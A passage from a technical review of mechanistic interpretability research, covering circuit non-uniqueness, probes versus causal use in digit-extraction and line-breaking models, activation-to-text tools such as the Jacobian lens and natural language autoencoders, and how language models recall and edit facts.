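The mappings for language models generalised poorly. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. An algorithm that compares positions in a sentence should work for any names, so the mapping had probably memorised facts about particular names.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, since researchers can use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. In their view, a good explanation should also generalise, predicting what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants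 of a task. For example, variants of a task about whether a price falls within a range might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

This reply is the most convincing one for language models, because predicting new behaviour is much of the reason for wanting an algorithm. It helps less with XOR, which has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, the average number of valid circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

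A finding can also generalise and still be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect generalised to ten new questions, where the drop was 24%.

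Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on the signal from these neurons, but the test gave no evidence that the signal carries information about a particular capital. Without this last test, it would have been easy to conclude that the neurons store the answer.

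Testing with more kinds of intervention can also reduce the number of explanations that fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone passes the usual test. The paper shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation unique in this case. These interventions rule out an explanation with only one pathway, for example, because it wrongly implies that the network will fail without that pathway. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers should have to justify leaving a component out. Neither proposal guarantees a unique answer for networks in general.

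### Accepting several descriptions

Another response is to give up on uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several successful explanations is the true one. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

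*Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) defends a related view of physical computation. Even if every system implements every computation in some sense, the claim that a system implements a particular computation can still be substantive, given a contextually relevant way of describing the system. For neural networks, this would mean reporting an algorithm together with the kinds of mapping that the researchers allowed. The claim "this network runs the algorithm under a linear mapping" can be false even if "this network runs the algorithm" is trivially true.

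It is reasonable to accept several descriptions when they differ in their level of detail or make the same predictions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in Pythia models that had different connections but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The paper concerns explanations that end up in regulatory statements, where an answer that depended on an analyst's settings would be a serious problem. If two circuits do different things, a repair based on one may fail in the full model.

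### When two descriptions are the same

To tell whether two interpretations conflict, researchers need a rule for when they are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples. Given two models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then test whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two models run the same algorithm, either result should be equally likely. If they don't, the model should nearly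 always be closer to its own variant. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each model, and s is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. Models with the same algorithm should win about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If they win all of them, s is 2n and the score is 0.

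Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name task, the scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

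The method can therefore show that two models probably share an algorithm before anyone has worked out what that algorithm is. A researcher could then study the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one. But making the variants requires knowing each model's circuit, so the score may depend on which of several valid circuits the researcher starts from. The similarity measure also reintroduces the assumption that linear relationships are the ones that matter.

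The method compares networks, so it doesn't choose between two descriptions of a single network, but the principle behind it can still help with that choice. The XOR formulas that differ only in which activations count as "true" are equivalent, because any network that matches one matches the other. "At least one but not both" and "only A or only B" don't seem equivalent, since the second XOR network matched only versions of "at least one but not both".

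The principle also needs a limit on mappings. If any mapping were allowed, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues would make almost all algorithms for the same task equivalent, including sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva avoid this by defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

### Different neurons, same answer

Much of the evidence against uniqueness in language models concerns which components matter, and it does not always show that the algorithms differ. A second experiment in Yavuz's study helps to distinguish a difference in components from a difference in algorithms. It follows up a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To answer correctly, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar.

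Yavuz used 20 two-step questions of this kind and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question that a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

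In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's output was less certain. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects mostly added up, with few strong interactions between pairs. This suggests that separate subsets exist because many neurons each contribute a little to the answer. Any large enough group of them can then reverse a close decision, and a bigger lead takes more neurons to overturn. The two subsets would be parts of the same sum rather than rival procedures. In these cases, a description of how the contributions combine could be unique even though no particular set of neurons is.

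## Digit extraction and line breaking: when a decoded quantity is used

If two non-overlapping groups of neurons can each change an answer, individual neurons may be the wrong thing to study first. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) argued for studying representations instead. They compared a language model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and extracted a direction that separates the two sets of activations. They used this direction to monitor the model, and added it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The method does not require knowing which heads or neurons produce the direction.

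Zou and colleagues took the contrast between the two approaches from neuroscience. Barack and Krakauer (2021) describe two views of how brains produce thought. One, which they name after Charles Sherrington, explains thought by particular neurons and the connections between them. The other, named after John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons, which moves through a space of possible states. Zou and colleagues grouped circuit research with Sherrington's view and their own work with Hopfield's.

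The usual objection is that a direction can carry information the model never uses. Zou and colleagues tested their directions by intervening on them, which partly answers this. But changing the model's behaviour by adding a direction doesn't show what the model normally computes from it.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first used only probes and patching to try to explain how a model breaks lines of text. They made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for, at which tokens to look, or what shape the representations would have. They then used learned features and an attribution graph to work out what to investigate. The simplest account they reached was still geometric, and they regard the features and the geometry as two descriptions of the same thing.

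So researchers may need both approaches. Studying representations alone can go badly wrong, and this is easiest to see in a network whose task has an exact formula.

### Extracting a digit

In base 16, the number 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find such digits. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a position D, counted from 0 at the right. The answer is

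y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder on division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 255/16 ≈ 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is 15.

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. A probe can look for the result of each step. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that did not occur in training.

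The probes decoded every quantity the formula requires. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a linear readout explains, so a perfect readout has an R² of 1.

| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D, rounded or not | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

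The last column shows that the probes weren't relying only on simple correlations with the inputs. The quantities also peak in the order the algorithm would compute them. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

A check by Darade and Thorat weakens that conclusion. When they repeated the probing on the same networks with their initial random weights, the intermediate quantities were still substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Even a random transformer mixes N, B and D in many ways at each token, and a linear probe can combine enough of these mixtures to approximate a quantity the network has not learned to compute. Training still improved decoding, closing 98% of the gap between the initial R² and a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but at most about 33% for the quotients at the token for D.

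### What the answer depends on

The standard prompt ends with D and then a marker, after which the network writes its answer as two decimal digits. Attention only reads from earlier tokens, so a quotient at the token for D can affect the answer only if the output positions read it from there, which gives the researchers a single route to test.

They first blocked the route in some layers and changed nothing else. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it only to 91.04%. When they blocked layer 1 as well, it fell to 35.06%. The output positions therefore get most of the information they need from D very early. The quotients are most decodable slightly later but can already be decoded this early, so the timing doesn't establish what the output positions read.

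Darade and Thorat used patching to test whether the model uses the quotient. They ran a second prompt, the donor, and let the output positions read the donor's token for D in every layer while the rest of the run stayed the same. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor asks for digit 1 of 100 in base 16. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so the answer should change from 15 to 6 if the output positions read the quotient from D.

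| What differs in the donor | Keeps the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions take only the requested position from this token. A probe can read the quotient there almost perfectly, but the answer does not depend on it.

The researchers also searched the whole network for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. The circuits they found kept about 28% of the possible connections between tokens and got 93.40% of the answers right. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three. N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, and the first digit of the answer also feeds into the second. When the researchers varied the search thresholds, they found no stable connection that combined the three inputs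 before the output.

This result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D. The network may still divide, round down and take a remainder there, in which case the formula would give the correct operations, but the probes would have indicated the wrong location for them. The search also doesn't prove that the circuit is the only one or the smallest. The formula still meets most of the criteria applied to any circuit, since it names its variables, can run in the network's place and is far shorter than the weights. Only the test of internal steps reveals a problem, and a researcher who relied on probes would have missed it.

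Darade and Thorat suggest that when a network computes something it doesn't use, the computation may be a side effect. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so an operation that is useful at the output can produce similar quantities at the token for D, where the network doesn't use them.

### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although its input includes neither the width nor the number of characters in each token. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit.

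Claude 3.5 Haiku is good at this. On prose that the researchers had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line. The attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt suggested a procedure:

1. Count the characters in the current line.
2. Get the line width from the earlier lines.
3. Compare the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Break the line if the next word is longer than that.

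The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues call it a manifold, which here means a curve on which each point stands for a count. A linear probe can read the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the model does not represent the count as a distance along one direction. Ten learned features cover the curve. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger.

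A curve that bends through six dimensions is a sensible compromise because it keeps nearby counts distinguishable while using few dimensions. If the model placed 150 counts along a straight line, it would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions.

Several attention heads build the curve together, using the last line break as a reference point. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends to the line break and contributes an estimate of about 16 characters, or four tokens of about four characters each. It then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens, raises its estimate, and corrects it if those tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads do the same but switch at different points in the line. The summed outputs of five such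 heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

This step resembles the bags of heuristics in arithmetic, since no head counts characters exactly and the model adds up rough estimates. The sum is also imprecise. Probes for the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters after layer 1, although later layers sharpen the estimate. Unlike the output of an unordered bag, the sum is a variable that the next step of the procedure uses.

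### Comparing the count with the width

Line-break tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the two curves by rotating one of them.

A circle shows how this works. Suppose the model represents a count i and a width k as points on a circle, at angles θi and θk. The dot product of the two points, which a head uses to decide how much to attend, is cos(θ(k − i)). This is highest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product becomes

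cos(θ(k − i − ε))

and is highest when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. If the model represented each quantity as a single number, the dot product would be i × k, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end. The real curves are more complicated than a circle, but the heads' weights shift them in this way. As a line nears its end, a boundary head attends more strongly to the previous line break, and its output signals that the end is close.

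The first boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do, so one head is not enough to distinguish these distances. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

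### Changing the count

All of this could still be a description of decodable but idle quantities, as in the digit network. Gurnee and colleagues therefore changed the count itself. Let μ₄₂ be the average activation over all tokens at which the count is 42, and μ_c the average for another count c. They replaced the activation a at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

in three early layers, and made a matching change at the token before. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. A similar change to the estimate of characters remaining, which takes up only two dimensions, also moved the break. When they erased the dimensions for the count instead, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere.

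Gurnee and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, such as ">>" and "||", and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to be more disruptive.

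A program that carried out the four steps exactly would not make this mistake. The steps describe what the model does on ordinary text, but predicting its errors also requires knowing something about how the heads find the start of a line. The account still predicts errors better than the three steps for choosing a name in GPT-2, which predict none.

The account of line breaking is still incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines. It might use the length of the longest line or a weighted average of recent ones. They also left open how the model handles words that span several tokens, and they think the final decision involves more than the flat boundary.

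The geometry supplies the algorithm's variables (the count, the width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word), and the circuit adds up estimates, rotates one curve against another and compares two lengths. A description in terms of separate features would also be true, but it would need many features and many more connections between them. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could avoid it because they knew how to order the counts, which they expect to be much harder for concepts with no obvious scale.

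Features are also easy to misread. The researchers found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on text of known widths. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that automatically generated labels often miss what such features do in counting.

### Reading words from activations

A researcher using a probe must decide in advance what to look for. Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations into words, so they can find quantities that nobody thought to look for. As with probes, researchers still need to test whether the model uses what the tools find.

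*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. It starts from a simple measurement: change an activation slightly and see how the model's final-layer activations change, both at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. The researchers average it over many tokens and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The lens then reads an activation h as

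lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where W is the model's own output matrix, norm is its layer normalisation and softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. An older method called the logit lens leaves out J, which works in late layers but often gives meaningless words in earlier ones.

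For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swapped how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

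Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In a further experiment on 90 prompts, the researchers fitted an ordinary probe for the hidden step and split its direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which made up about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and a larger remainder. Swapping the lens part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values. So a probe can detect the right concept even if most of the information in it has little to do with how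 the model reaches its answer.

### Words the model doesn't need

The evidence that a model uses a decoded quantity comes from swapping it for another, and in some tasks the swap doesn't have the expected effect. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and asked different questions about them. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the question. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish despite the swap, so only the answer about the author depended on the decoded word.

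The lens can also miss a quantity that the model uses. The researchers tested line breaking again with 11 passages and newer models. While the model continued the text and wrapped it correctly, the lens showed essentially no numbers, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

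The earlier study showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a count to break lines. If the newer models work similarly, they use one form of the count for line breaks and produce another, which they can report or reason with, only when a question calls for it. A tool that reads the reportable form gives a poor picture of the line-breaking circuit. The later study suggests that this division is general, and that the lens picks out a small workspace that models use for reporting and flexible reasoning, while routine processing largely bypasses it.

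The lens has other limitations. It works with single tokens, so someone who sees only "photo" cannot tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In the last layers it mostly shows the next word of the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses each readout as an average over outputs the model might produce, and finds that it contains both predictions of the next few tokens and more important concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the lens as an imperfect approximation of a space that the model doesn't always use. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as a preliminary result, that their improved J++ lens shows intermediate steps more reliably, mainly because it leaves out groups of activations that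 add noise to the average.

### Explanations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

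‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable. It stays readable because both copies first learn from summaries that another model wrote, and because a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations by editing them. In the poem about a carrot, the explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model had instructions stating that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Changing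 "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. The edit named no number, so a simple push towards a particular word does not easily explain the effect.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows less than most readers assume. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They prefer the standard of the Dallas experiment, where the explanation implied a prediction that could have failed. They accept that the edits to the reward show a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. It could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

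In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from a published autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. This made the reconstruction worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation definitely encoded. But the reconstruction stayed good when the explanations were paraphrased and got much worse when the content words were removed, so it seems to rely on the general subject rather than the details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that published autoencoders largely summarise the model's input, with many invented quotations.

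Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend similar caution. They look for recurring themes in explanations and confirm important findings by other means. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. It showed that features for an answer ending in 91 were present before the model called the tool, and that they influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did.

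### Information that never reaches the answer

In the digit network, the unused quotient does no harm because the network gets the right answer another way. Language models also contain information that they fail to use when it would help.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could decode from six open models with what the models answered. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, also trained to act as an assistant. On statements with and without negation, probes could tell true from false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected this.

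To find out what had changed, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. From the middle layers on, the states at the tokens after the statement carried the improvement, while those at the statement itself did not. In earlier layers, the states at the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models Laubrock traced. So post-training mostly changed how the models use the information to produce an answer.

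Post-training can also make this worse. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes and simple counts of words and phrases both separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not. They often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. The models must have been using some of the evidence the wrong way round, because a general tendency to answer "human" would shift all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged. On average, post-training made their answers less sensitive to the difference between human and AI texts.

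Laubrock changed the direction by adding just 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the post-training data. Answers then improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the models ranked chat messages in reverse. A probe trained on news texts in the base model made the same error on chats, so the models had probably learned to use a cue that works for news but misleads for chats. A probe trained on chats would not have revealed this, because it would have found whatever information best separates those texts, whether or not the models' answers depend on it.

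## Recalling a fact: information from the prompt and from the weights

The open language model Pythia 2.8B can complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The answer has to come from the weights, as when a model completes "Barack" with "Obama". But it also depends on the name in the prompt, since the same weights should give "baseball" for "Babe Ruth".

Most representations depend on both the prompt and the weights. When a model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan, the answer can't be split into a percentage from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a part from its width and a part from its height. Researchers can more usefully ask at which token and in which layer the sport enters the activations, and what would change it. Making the model answer "golf" without mentioning golf in the prompt would require changing the weights or the activations.

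### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save all the activations.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
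3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token and layer. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the activation in layer 15 of 48 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there brought back only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

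Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers act as a memory. They take in a vector that stands for the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote new facts into the memory. An MLP's second matrix W turns the neurons' activity k into an output v. Their editing method, ROME, takes the k for "Space Needle", finds a v that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

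Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the neurons' activity on ordinary text, and the vector Λ makes Ŵk equal to v. Ŵ disturbs the other stored pairs less than any other matrix that stores the new pair. The edits worked for 99.8% of 10,000 facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked for 99.6%, so this success rate is weak evidence for the memory hypothesis.

### From the name to the answer

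Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact gets from the subject's name to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. In a few neighbouring layers at a time, they stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which says what to look up, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the damage came in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues describe three steps:

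1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name.
2. The relation, such as "plays the sport of", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's token.

To check the first step, they converted the activation at the subject's last token into scores for words. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

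The third step concerns what attention adds at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top-ranked word in this contribution matched the model's answer in at least one layer. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's token, so the heads select an attribute instead of passing on the most prominent one.

This is close to a two-line program that looks up the subject's attributes, then selects the one that answers the prompt. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chains two such lookups.

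Later work has kept this outline but complicated both steps. Attention heads do some of the lookup along with the MLPs. Geva and colleagues themselves found that in 30% to 39% of extractions, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. The selection seems to work by adding up the contributions of different heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes subject heads, which extract attributes of the subject regardless of which one the prompt is about, from relation heads, which raise the scores of sports in general without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. "Basketball" gets the highest score because several kinds of head contribute to it, much as several heuristics can together single out the answer to an arithmetic problem.

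The location of a fact also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, extracted a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. On the facts used to find them, the circuits ranked the right answer among their top ten words 73% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the full model. The circuit for countries' languages scored 100%, and the one for the colour inside a fruit scored 20%. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%. A circuit can carry over to new facts if it captures a route that facts of the same kind share and includes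 whole MLP layers, with all the facts stored in them.

### A table with no shorter description

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the lookup itself by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. For athletes with two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's token. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, then turn the combined vector into one from which a linear probe can read the sport.

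They couldn't work out how the neurons do this. One hypothesis was that single neurons recognise a full name in one step, but the neurons that signalled the sport depended on earlier neurons that had already begun combining the parts of the name. Another was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. Such a code would carry no information about the sport, yet the probe's accuracy rose steadily through those first layers. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, they largely gave up.

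In a later post in the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that there may be nothing simpler to find. To explain a network as a circuit, researchers need meaningful intermediate values, such as the running total in a sum, that apply to many inputs and help determine the output. Unrelated facts have no such values. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Researchers can always describe a neuron as a table (3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on) and the network's output as a sum of such tables, but this description is no more informative than the original list of athletes and sports.

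The counting argument about short programs applies here too. If the three sports were equally common and names gave no clue to them, 1,500 entries would take about 1,500 × log₂3 ≈ 2,400 bits, and no method could compress a typical table of this kind much further. A table was a poor description of the three-digit sums because a short rule could replace it, but it may be the shortest description of unrelated facts. The table can also replace the model's lookup, and it reproduces the model's mistakes if it lists the model's own answers. But it has no internal steps to test, and it can't be used to predict the answer for a name that isn't on the list.

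Real facts follow some patterns. The surname token alone predicts an athlete's sport better than chance, and the cultural origin of a name may also help. The Google DeepMind team compares such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works and the exceptions have to be memorised. Researchers can hope to find the general rule in these cases, but not one that explains the exceptions.

The argument is also more about what the table contains than how a network stores it. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs MLPs that store a given set of facts without training, so people can write down at least one storage scheme, though trained models may use a quite different one.

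Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a useful vector, and studying how later layers use that vector. This seems sensible, since an ordinary program can also consult a database whose contents nobody could deduce from the code. But they count their failure to explain the early layers as evidence against the goal of reverse engineering everything in a model.

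### Where a fact can be changed

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little relationship between where tracing suggests a fact is stored and where the fact is easiest to change. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the study compared the tracing effect in a layer with how well ROME could change the fact by editing that layer. The correlation was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

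ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing did no better when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where scores varied more. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

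They suggest that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact but doesn't identify the best place to change it.

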